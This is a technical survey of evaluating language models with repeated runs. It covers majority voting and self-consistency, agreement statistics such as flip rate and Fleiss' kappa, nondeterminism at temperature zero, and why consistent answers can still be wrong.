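With three or more labels, the correct one can win without a majority. If a model gives the correct label in 40% of runs and each of two wrong labels in 30%, taking three votes and breaking ties at random raises accuracy to 42.4%. With two labels, three votes lower accuracy from 40% to 35.2%. As the number of votes grows, the result converges on the model's most frequent answer, whether right or wrong.

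Chen and colleagues give an example of the second kind from AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to classify as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. On one claim, GPT-3.5 chose the correct label in 34% of runs and the same wrong label in 56%. Voting over enough runs therefore lowers the chance of a correct answer on this claim from 34% to almost zero.

How soon the vote settles depends on the gap between the two most frequent answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound for K independent votes:

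P(the vote returns the most frequent answer) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) · exp(−K · γ² / 2)

where m is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the top two. For the AVERITEC claim, m is 4 and γ is 0.22, so the bound guarantees 95% after 170 votes. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation puts the number nearer 50. A gap half as large would need about four times as many votes.

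*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, as more replies are sampled, voted accuracy on a whole test approaches the share of items on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. A single-run score instead estimates the chance that one reply is correct. A model's most frequent answer can be correct on 60% of items even when only 45% of its replies are correct.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency means sampling several chains of thought for a question and keeping the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), when testers usually took a single chain by greedy decoding. Because the vote depends only on final answers, two chains that reach the same answer by incompatible arguments count as agreeing. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K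 rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten chains, because most of the gain comes early.

The lower of those two figures comes from greedy decoding, which can beat an average sampled run. On a set of algebra questions, for example, Google's smaller UL2 model scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, about 19.7% with one sampled chain and 26.9% with a majority vote over 40 chains. The vote gained about 3 points over greedy decoding but about 7 over a single sampled chain. Testers who report the gain from voting need to say which baseline they used.

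Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains of thought should agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones, since there are many ways to go wrong. This is plausible in mathematics, where wrong answers can be spread over many numbers, so a correct answer can win with 30% of the votes. In a two-label task, every wrong run gives the same label, so the correct label needs more than half the votes.

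Voting was also tested on natural language inference, a classification task with two or three labels. On the e-SNLI dataset, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct-answer demonstrations, 81.0% with a single chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains. On RTE, a similar dataset, the three scores were 84.8%, 79.1% and 86.3%. Voting more than made up for the accuracy lost by adding reasoning. But the direct-answer prompt was run only once, so the comparison does not show that reasoning was worth adding, because a vote over 40 direct answers might have scored as high.

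### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of voting on each question separately. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Each model answered every question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. The last row of the table is calculated from Bahuguna's counts of how often the most common answer was correct.

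| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 runs | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 112 (56.6%) | 130 (65.7%) |
| Questions whose most frequent answer was wrong | 125 (63.1%) | 136 (68.7%) |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions, and arithmetic explains nearly all of this effect. If a model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, a large vote will almost always return it, so voting does worse than a single run unless the model never gives the correct answer. A model with a voted accuracy of 37% has a wrong most frequent answer on 63% of questions, so voting can be expected to hurt most of them. If the same model's most frequent answer were right on 80% of the questions in another test, voting would help or make no difference on most of that test's questions.

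The average can still rise, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. A correct answer that loses a large vote has a probability below one half, so accuracy on that question can fall by at most 50 points. With four options, a correct answer can win with a probability just over one quarter, so accuracy can rise by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70, all within these limits.

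Even the small average gain is doubtful for Qwen. Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and kept the other 151 for testing them. On those 151, Qwen scored 31.8% both with a single run and with 64 votes, so its entire gain came from the 47 exploratory questions. Accuracy on the 151 stayed within about half a point at every number of votes, rather than rising and then falling as in the GPT-3.5 results. These questions varied greatly in difficulty, so a mix of easy and hard items doesn't guarantee a rise and fall, though it makes one possible.

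In Bahuguna's study, a tester who knew the answers could choose the best number of votes for each question and score perhaps 10 to 14 points more than with single runs. Bahuguna also tried two simple rules for deciding when to vote without knowing the answers, one of them based on agreement between runs. Neither clearly beat always taking 64 votes.

### Reasoning models repeat the same wrong answers

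A majority vote works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Reasoning models' wrong answers may vary less, but these models differ from others in many ways besides reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, therefore used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. The study also included four other models for comparison, for a total of 74,944 runs, half of them from the two Qwen3 models.

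Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide with a collision index. For a question with n wrong runs, of which n_a give the particular wrong answer a,

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The index C is the chance that two wrong runs, picked at random, give the same answer. If five of the eight runs are wrong and three of those answer 12 while two answer 15, then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. The index is 1 when all the wrong answers match and 0 when they all differ. Althoubi averaged it over the questions with at least two wrong runs.

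| Benchmark | Answer format | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off to on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off to on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| AIME | open | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| AMC | open | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. On the three mathematics sets, it rose partly because the models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. On the multiple-choice sets, the options were the same in both modes, so the wrong answers must have concentrated on fewer options. A general preference for, say, option A can't explain this, because the weights and the questions did not change.

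One alternative explanation is that the model solves the easier questions when it reasons, leaving only those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by comparing only questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.12. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence is that all nine are in the same direction.

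The experiment shows that switching reasoning on concentrates the errors, but it doesn't show how. A likely explanation is that longer reasoning catches slips, such as a dropped minus sign, which differ from run to run. The remaining errors would come from misreading the question or from a false belief, which recur across runs. With reasoning off, the two models still wrote more than 1,000 tokens per question on average, so the experiment compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than with a bare label.

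Reasoning concentrates the models' errors, which should make voting less useful, but it also leaves fewer questions where that concentration matters. If most runs are right, the vote is right however the errors are distributed. The distribution matters only on questions where fewer than half of the runs are right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone. With reasoning on, the danger zone shrank from 37% of questions to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons, because the models made fewer errors.

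On MATH-500, majority voting removed about the same share of errors with reasoning on as with it off. A vote over eight runs raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, removing 32% of its errors, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, removing 31%. For Qwen3-32B, the shares were 30% with reasoning off and 29% with it on. Qwen3-8B gained about three times as many points with reasoning off because it had more errors to remove, so comparing points alone would wrongly suggest that reasoning made voting much less effective.

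This balance did not hold on the other four benchmarks together, where voting removed 16% of the remaining errors for the study's reasoning models and 9% for the others. There is also some sign of the expected harm when only a minority of the runs were right. In those cases, the vote still picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

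Concentration has no effect when there are only two labels, because every wrong run on a question gives the same answer and the index is always 1. Reasoning can therefore change how often a model is wrong about sarcasm, but not how its wrong answers are distributed.

Weighting the votes, which could let a correct minority answer win, brought no clear gain in accuracy in two studies. Wang and colleagues weighted each chain by its probability under the model and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods, using signals such as the length of the reply and the probability of the answer, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

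### Models with few errors left

The strongest models of 2025 gained very little from voting on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) compared each model's first run with a vote over all five runs on 1,037 questions from past tests. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | First run | Five votes | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net share of errors removed |
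|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 18 | 0 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 13 | 4 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 9 | 2 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9 | 68.9 | 99 | 48 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7 | 62.6 | 98 | 58 | 9% |

Majority voting raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points for the six larger models and by 4 to 5 points for the two small ones. Ku concludes that the larger models' errors are deterministic, meaning that they give the same wrong answer every time, so voting can't correct them. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 better than GPT-5. GPT-5 gained little because it got only about 28 questions wrong on its first run. The vote corrected 18 of them, so most of its errors were occasional slips.

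The small models gained more points but also lost more correct answers. In the 7B model, the vote introduced about 6 new errors for every 10 it corrected. On many questions this model's most common answer was wrong, so when the first run was correct by chance, the vote replaced its answer with a wrong one.

On a more recent LSAT with 77 questions, which none of the models could have seen in training, voting changed the larger models' scores by at most two questions. Five runs cost five times as much as one, which may be worth paying if each error is expensive. In a ranking of strong models, a gap of a point or two can come entirely from using a five-run vote for one model and a single run for another.

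### Votes over different prompts and different models

A majority vote can combine answers from repeated runs of one prompt or from reworded versions of it. Repeated runs differ only through sampling, so a vote over them can't correct an error that the prompt causes. If an instruction leads the model to treat "not sarcastic" as the safe choice, adding runs won't change the result. A vote over reworded prompts converges on the most frequent answer across the wordings, so it can correct an error that one wording causes, but not one that appears under most of them.

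*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* took one vote from each of four prompts. Two prompts asked for a single letter and two for the name of the label, and their wording ranged from brief to detailed. Four votes can tie, so the researchers broke ties either at random or by the certainty the model stated for each answer. When stated certainty broke the ties, voting raised accuracy on the sentences about disputed topics by an average of 4.5 points over ten models, and by 2.8 points on a second dataset of arguments from debate websites. Breaking ties at random gave almost the same result, but weighting every vote by stated certainty cut the gain on the first dataset to 2.4 points.

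Majority voting raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.4 points on the first dataset, to 80.4%, and by half a point on the second. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gained more on the first dataset, rising from 77.2% to 82.1%. It scored lower than GPT-5.2 on individual prompts and higher after voting, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

These gains are relative to the average score of the four prompts. A tester who could pick the best prompt in advance would start from a higher score and gain less from the vote. The model also sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the vote removed some random variation between runs as well as the effect of the prompt's wording. Separating the two would require a second vote over four runs of a single prompt.

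A poor prompt can lower the accuracy of a majority vote. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.1 1B, scored 42.2% with all four prompts and 47.6% with one removed. GPT-5.2 scored highest with all four.

In the original work on self-consistency, voting over varied prompts raised accuracy much less than voting over sampled chains. Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one greedy chain, 18.6% with a vote over three sets of demonstrations, 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the demonstrations and 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled chains. Each varied prompt contributed only its greedy answer, so the answers being voted on were probably less varied. When a model classifies by answering directly, there are no chains to vary, and the wording of the prompt may matter more.

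Different models also tend to fail on the same items, which limits how much a vote across them can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and the majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions. If the models had been equally accurate and had made their errors independently, the majority answer would have been right on at least 98%. But when several models missed a question, they usually chose the same wrong option.

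A majority vote helps a tester who can't tell beforehand which model is best. In Manrique and colleagues' test, the vote beat the average model by about 10 points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, so someone with no labelled questions would have done better to take the vote than to pick a model at random. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions could identify the best model and should use it. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because they compare the vote with the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5% alone.

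They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and describe the models as collectively knowing the answers. The figure can't show that, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

In open-ended tasks, the right answer may not be among the candidates. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 competition mathematics problems and took 16 runs for each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 runs only 43% of the time, so even a perfect way of choosing between the answers would have left most of the errors.

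Ma and Zhang also tested whether a second model could correct the first. They kept the first model's vote unless at least five of the second model's eight runs agreed on a different answer, then repeated the test with stricter thresholds. A stronger second model improved the weakest model's results at some thresholds, but a simple vote among the stronger model's eight runs alone always scored higher than the combination.

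## Agreement between runs as a measure of stability

A majority vote records one label per item and discards how many runs agreed on it. A model whose three runs agree on every tweet can end up with the same voted labels as a model whose runs split two to one on every tweet, so the two look equally stable in a table of voted scores. A study that publishes only voted labels has therefore reduced the effect of instability without measuring it. To measure it, the tester has to compute an agreement statistic from the separate runs.

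### Agreement statistics on five items

Suppose a model labels five tweets three times each, and S stands for "sarcastic" and N for "not sarcastic".

| Tweet | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Voted label | Reference label | Vote share | Matching pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | S | S | S | 3/3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | N | N | N | N | N | 3/3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | N | N | N | N | S | 3/3 | 3 of 3 |
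| 4 | S | S | N | S | S | 2/3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | N | S | N | N | N | 2/3 | 1 of 3 |

Vote share is the share of runs that gave an item's most common label. It averages 87% here. The flip rate is the remainder, 13%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses it to study models as judges, which read two answers to a question and name the better one:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict) / (number of runs)

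Percent agreement usually means the share of pairs of runs that give the same label. Three runs form three pairs, and a two-to-one split has only one matching pair, so the average over the five tweets is 73%. A stricter version counts only the items on which every run agrees, which gives 60%. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) call this the total agreement rate in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. A paper could report "agreement" of 87%, 73% or 60% for the same fifteen labels.

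The flip rate measures how often a run departs from the majority, and two single runs differ from each other more often than that. In the table the flip rate is 13%, while 27% of pairs differ. Yagubyan therefore underestimates the effect of a rerun when concluding, from an average flip rate of about 14%, that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if someone ran them again.

The number of runs also affects some of these statistics. If a model gives one of two labels 95% of the time, three runs all agree in 86% of cases, but ten runs all agree in only 60%. The flip rate is too low when there are few runs. A model that picks between two labels with equal probability has an average flip rate of only 25% over three runs, because one label always gets at least two votes. The expected share of matching pairs is the same for any number of runs, so it is the safest figure to compare between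 studies.

Some agreement arises by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by asking how often two runs would match if the model drew its labels at random, in the proportions it actually used:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = Σ_y q_y²

P is the share of matching pairs and q_y is the share of all runs that gave label y. The model answered S in 6 of 15 runs, so the agreement expected by chance is P_e = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and κ = (0.733 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.44. κ is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

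Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that makes up 95% of answers. Random labelling at that rate would produce 90.5% agreement, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Kappa can be low or undefined when a label is rare or absent, even if agreement is high. Suppose a model labels 100 tweets twice and answers "sarcastic" once in 200 answers. Agreement is 99%, but kappa is slightly below zero, because the only "sarcastic" label did not recur. If the model never answers "sarcastic", kappa is zero divided by zero. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) reports that model judges agreed with themselves 99.80% of the time on one yes-or-no question, with a kappa of only 0.523. Shergadwala treats such values as statistical artefacts and prefers Gwet's AC1,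 a different chance correction, which came to 0.996. Dismissing the low kappa goes too far when the goal is to find sarcasm, because it matters whether the rare positive labels recur. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, use both percent agreement and kappa. Adding the count of each label shows why the two differ.

Accuracy can stay the same between runs while individual labels change, so stable accuracy can't replace any of these statistics. Runs 2 and 3 in the table both score 60% but give different labels to tweets 4 and 5, because the differences cancel out in the total.

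### Repeating a prompt and changing it

What agreement between runs measures depends on what the tester held fixed. Repeating the same prompt with the same model version, decoding settings and parser tests repeatability. Changing something that should not matter, such as the wording, the order of the options or the choice of demonstrations, tests robustness. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the models that changed a fifth of their labels when He and colleagues reordered the codebook would probably have given almost the same labels each time if either version had been run twice.

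Published studies sometimes mix variation from sampling with variation from the order of the answers. Yagubyan describes 50 repeats of each comparison as identical, but randomised which of the two answers came first. Some of the changes in verdict may therefore come from position bias rather than sampling.

A robustness test also needs a change that does not alter the right answer. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked models to pick 20 promising genes from a table of statistics, using two prompts meant to be equivalent. Under one prompt, the model had to weigh each gene's effect size together with its statistical significance, and under the other it had to rank genes mainly by effect size. A model that follows these instructions should return different lists, so low overlap between them is not evidence of fragility.

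### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where in theory its output should not change. Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, the best run scored as much as 15 points higher than the worst.

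The text of the replies varied far more than the answers parsed from them. On a task about following directions, with three demonstrations in the prompt, all ten of GPT-4o's parsed answers matched on 99.6% of the questions, but the full replies were identical on only 46%. On college mathematics, with five demonstrations, all the parsed answers matched on 50% of the questions, and the full replies were identical on none.

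Atil and colleagues also report gaps of about 70 points between the best and worst "possible" accuracy. They calculate these accuracies by taking the best or worst answer to each question across all ten runs, and no single run scored that high or that low.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The scores for each token therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the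 service. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues its reply from a different token.

He sampled 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After he replaced the relevant routines with versions whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

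Two runs have more chances to differ when the model writes a chain of thought, which can take hundreds of tokens, than when it gives only a label, which takes a few. Atil and colleagues found that longer replies went with lower agreement. A prompting method can therefore change how repeatable a model is just by changing how much it writes.

Testers who run a model on their own computers can avoid the problem. Atil and colleagues got identical results from Llama-3-8B on local hardware with no speed optimisations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on the Thinking Machines routines, for a widely used program that serves open models. Such modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Customers of a commercial service usually have no such option. Anthropic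 warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

Testers cannot control the temperature of many reasoning models. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Microsoft lists the setting as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model says it has no effect. The study also reports that DeepSeek-R1, given the same prompt twice with the temperature at zero, reached the same answer by two different derivations. A statement such as "we set the temperature to zero for all models" may therefore be untrue for some of them. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses an asterisk in its results to mark models whose temperature cannot be controlled.

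### Removing the variation or averaging over it

At temperature zero, agreement between runs no longer shows how close a decision was. If the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 51% on one tweet and 99% on another, it will answer "sarcastic" almost every time on both, even though the first decision was much closer.

*GYROval* cites a related warning by the statistician Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may only move the variation from the runs to the items. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Averaging many runs at temperature 1 gives each item a score equal to its probability, with a variance of 1/12 across items. At temperature zero, each item scores either 0 or 1, and the variance is 1/4. The test then needs three times as many items to estimate average performance with the same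 precision. A single run at temperature 1 also has a variance of 1/4, so the advantage comes from averaging many runs.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two approaches directly. They asked three open models whether machine-written summaries were consistent with their source articles, a task with two labels. They ran each model three times with sampling on and also tested it with sampling off. The scores in the table are average recall, the mean of the accuracy on each class.

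| Model | Krippendorff's alpha between runs | Single run | Vote over three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The vote gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points over a single run. Turning sampling off should make the runs agree perfectly, but it did not improve performance. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it harms performance, but the figures don't establish this, since the losses are no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. The evidence for voting is stronger, as three sampled runs gave better labels than one run without sampling. They also provided the data for an agreement statistic, which the researchers would have lost by turning sampling off. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), lower temperatures also made models more consistent but had no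 clear relation to their accuracy.

### Stable answers can be wrong

A classifier that always answers "not sarcastic" agrees with itself perfectly, so perfect stability is compatible with having no ability at all.

Instability does say something about accuracy. On any item, the share of correct runs can't exceed the vote share, because the correct label can't be more common than the most common label. Averaged over a test,

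single-run accuracy ≤ average vote share

In the table of five tweets, the average vote share is 87% and the average accuracy of a run is 67%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from tweet 3, which the model mislabels in every run. A model with a low average vote share must make many errors against any fixed set of reference labels, but a model with a high one may or may not be accurate.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines whether agreement between runs indicates a correct answer. As part of a graduate course, 53 students put questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition, to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked each assigned question 50 times in each of two conditions, at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 runs. Ding then compared the vote share on each question with whether the most common answer was correct.

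Agreement between runs and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that higher agreement always went with correctness. The correlations were lower on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME. GPQA is more like a classification task than AIME because its questions have four answer options.

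The next table shows results for GPQA. Each result covers one student's 50 runs on one question. Agreement is high if at least 80% of those runs gave the same answer.

| Model and prompt | Results with high agreement | Wrong, all results | Wrong, high-agreement results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, zero-shot | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 42% | 28% |
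| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 77% | 52% | 48% |

The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement between runs, but that agreement barely indicated whether its answers were correct. Its results were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when agreement was high. For the mini model with a chain of thought, the error rate fell from 42% overall to 28% when agreement was high. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got strong agreement on a wrong answer. Ding acknowledges that some of these cases may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

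The data have weaknesses because the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and add that the files for individual runs do not include the decoding settings. Ding therefore repeated part of the study with dated model versions and one fixed prompt, asking 48 of the GPQA questions 20 times each. GPT-4.1 and its mini version both got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 81% of the questions and the mini version on 63%. This confirms that the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was also a poorer guide to correctness.

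The pattern may extend beyond OpenAI's models. In a smaller check on 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those high-agreement questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions.

Runs may also agree because the model keeps choosing the same letter, regardless of which answer it labels. To test this, Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 runs each. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for the mini version. Both models were thus less robust than their repeatability suggested, because part of the agreement on a fixed prompt came from the position of the options.

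Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for the mini version and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Ding attributes this to position bias as well, but the correct answers were spread equally over the four letters in the original order, so a plain preference for certain letters should have helped on some questions and hurt on others. The models may have memorised some questions in their published order. The drops could also be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

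In a gene study, Riasat set out to show the same gap between stability and correctness in scientific work. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each a table of gene statistics and ran every prompt ten times per model at temperature zero. Riasat measured the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes, every model returned the same list in all ten runs, a stability of 1.00. Overlap with the reference list was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude.

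The score of 0.14 means that GPT-5.2 picked 5 of the 20 reference genes. This is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because the prompt asked for a balance of effect size and significance, whereas the reference list used significance alone. A simpler task gives stronger evidence. The models had to list every gene whose adjusted p-value, a measure of significance, was above 0.05 and at most 0.10. Filtering the table shows that 35 genes qualified. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0.00, although repeated runs typically gave identical lists. Gemini's list apparently contained all 35 genes and about 90 others.

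In another task, the models had to list the genes with a value of 0.05 or less. There were none, so the correct answer was an empty list, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave. On a ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, so it may not have received the table intact. In that case its ten runs would have agreed just as well, so agreement can't reveal a fault in the set-up either.

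Labels can also repeat while the reasons for them change. Shergadwala had four models check texts against lists of yes-or-no rules at temperature zero, up to 90 times per text. The verdicts matched more than 99% of the time. But when the rule was a 200-word limit, only about 19% of a model's explanations gave the most common word count. The verdicts could still be right, since a text of 150 words passes whether the model counts 145 or 155. But the repeated verdict is not evidence that the model counted correctly, and the same miscounting could change the verdict on a text of 199 words.

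### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on whether the tester wants a figure for the whole test or a dependable label for each item. For the whole test, two or three runs are often enough, because the figure is an average over many items. If a model labels 1,400 tweets twice and the labels match on 90% of them, the margin of error is under 2 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in their agreement figures, so they used three.

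Judging the stability of individual items takes more runs. A model that gives one of two labels 70% of the time will give the same label in all three runs in 37% of cases, so three matching runs are weak evidence that an item is stable. The next table shows how many runs a vote needs to have a 95% chance of returning the more common of two labels.

| True share of the more common label | Runs needed |
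|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Yagubyan's results follow this pattern. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. A single run matched the majority verdict of the 50 in 86.6% of cases, which is also the average share of runs that gave the majority verdict. A vote over 3 runs matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs about 95%.

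Those averages combine two very different groups of comparisons. On 14 of the 29 comparisons, the flip rate averaged 2.9%, and a single run was enough to match the majority 90% of the time. On the other 15, it averaged 23.6%, and the same reliability took 15 runs, while even 50 runs were not enough for 95%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so an ordinary test set would probably contain fewer hard cases. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but some flips remained, so repeated runs were still useful.

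Most items settle quickly, so giving all of them the same number of runs is wasteful. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs for every item and 20 to 50 for those on which the runs still disagree. In a simulation by Ding, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used an average of 19.8 runs per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. If an item is still close to an even split after 50 runs, recording it as undecided is more honest than continuing to sample until one label has a clear lead.

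### Items on which people disagree

Instability may sometimes be an accurate response to an ambiguous item. In Yagubyan's study, the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the models scored each answer separately. If two answers are equally good and the judge has to choose one, a verdict that changes from run to run is more informative than a stable preference.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are less stable on subjective questions. Yagubyan's judges flipped more on coding, writing and reasoning tasks than on factual knowledge, though with so few tasks of each kind the differences could be due to chance. Shergadwala's judges were, if anything, slightly more stable on subjective questions, such as whether a text had a motivational tone, than on objective ones. Stability seems to depend on how close the decision is, and the subjective questions in Shergadwala's study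 may have had obvious answers for the texts it used.

Disagreement between a model's runs also does not necessarily match disagreement between people. Haldar and Hockenmaier also examined ratings of summaries on four qualities. The human experts agreed well on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article (alpha of 0.80), less on its fluency (0.59) and least on its relevance (0.40). But agreement between each model's own runs was very low on fluency.

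Comparing agreement between runs with agreement between annotators is also a mismatch, because repeated runs resemble one person answering the same question again, whereas annotators are different people. Yagubyan compares the judges' 86% consistency with an 81% agreement rate among human raters, although the 86% measures how often each model agrees with itself. The proper human counterpart would be how often people repeat their own labels, and Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the benchmarks they used contain no such data.

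A tester with several human labels per item can check whether a model's instability reflects disagreement among annotators. Suppose six of ten annotators call the train sentence sarcastic. A model that answers "sarcastic" in 60% of runs reproduces their division, while one that always answers "sarcastic" reproduces only the majority view. The second model scores higher on accuracy because it matches the majority label in every run, and a majority vote over many runs would give the same answer for both. A match on one sentence is weak evidence, because a model that answered "sarcastic" 60% of the time on every tweet would also match. Stronger evidence would be a model's share of "sarcastic" answers rising and falling with the annotators' share across many items.

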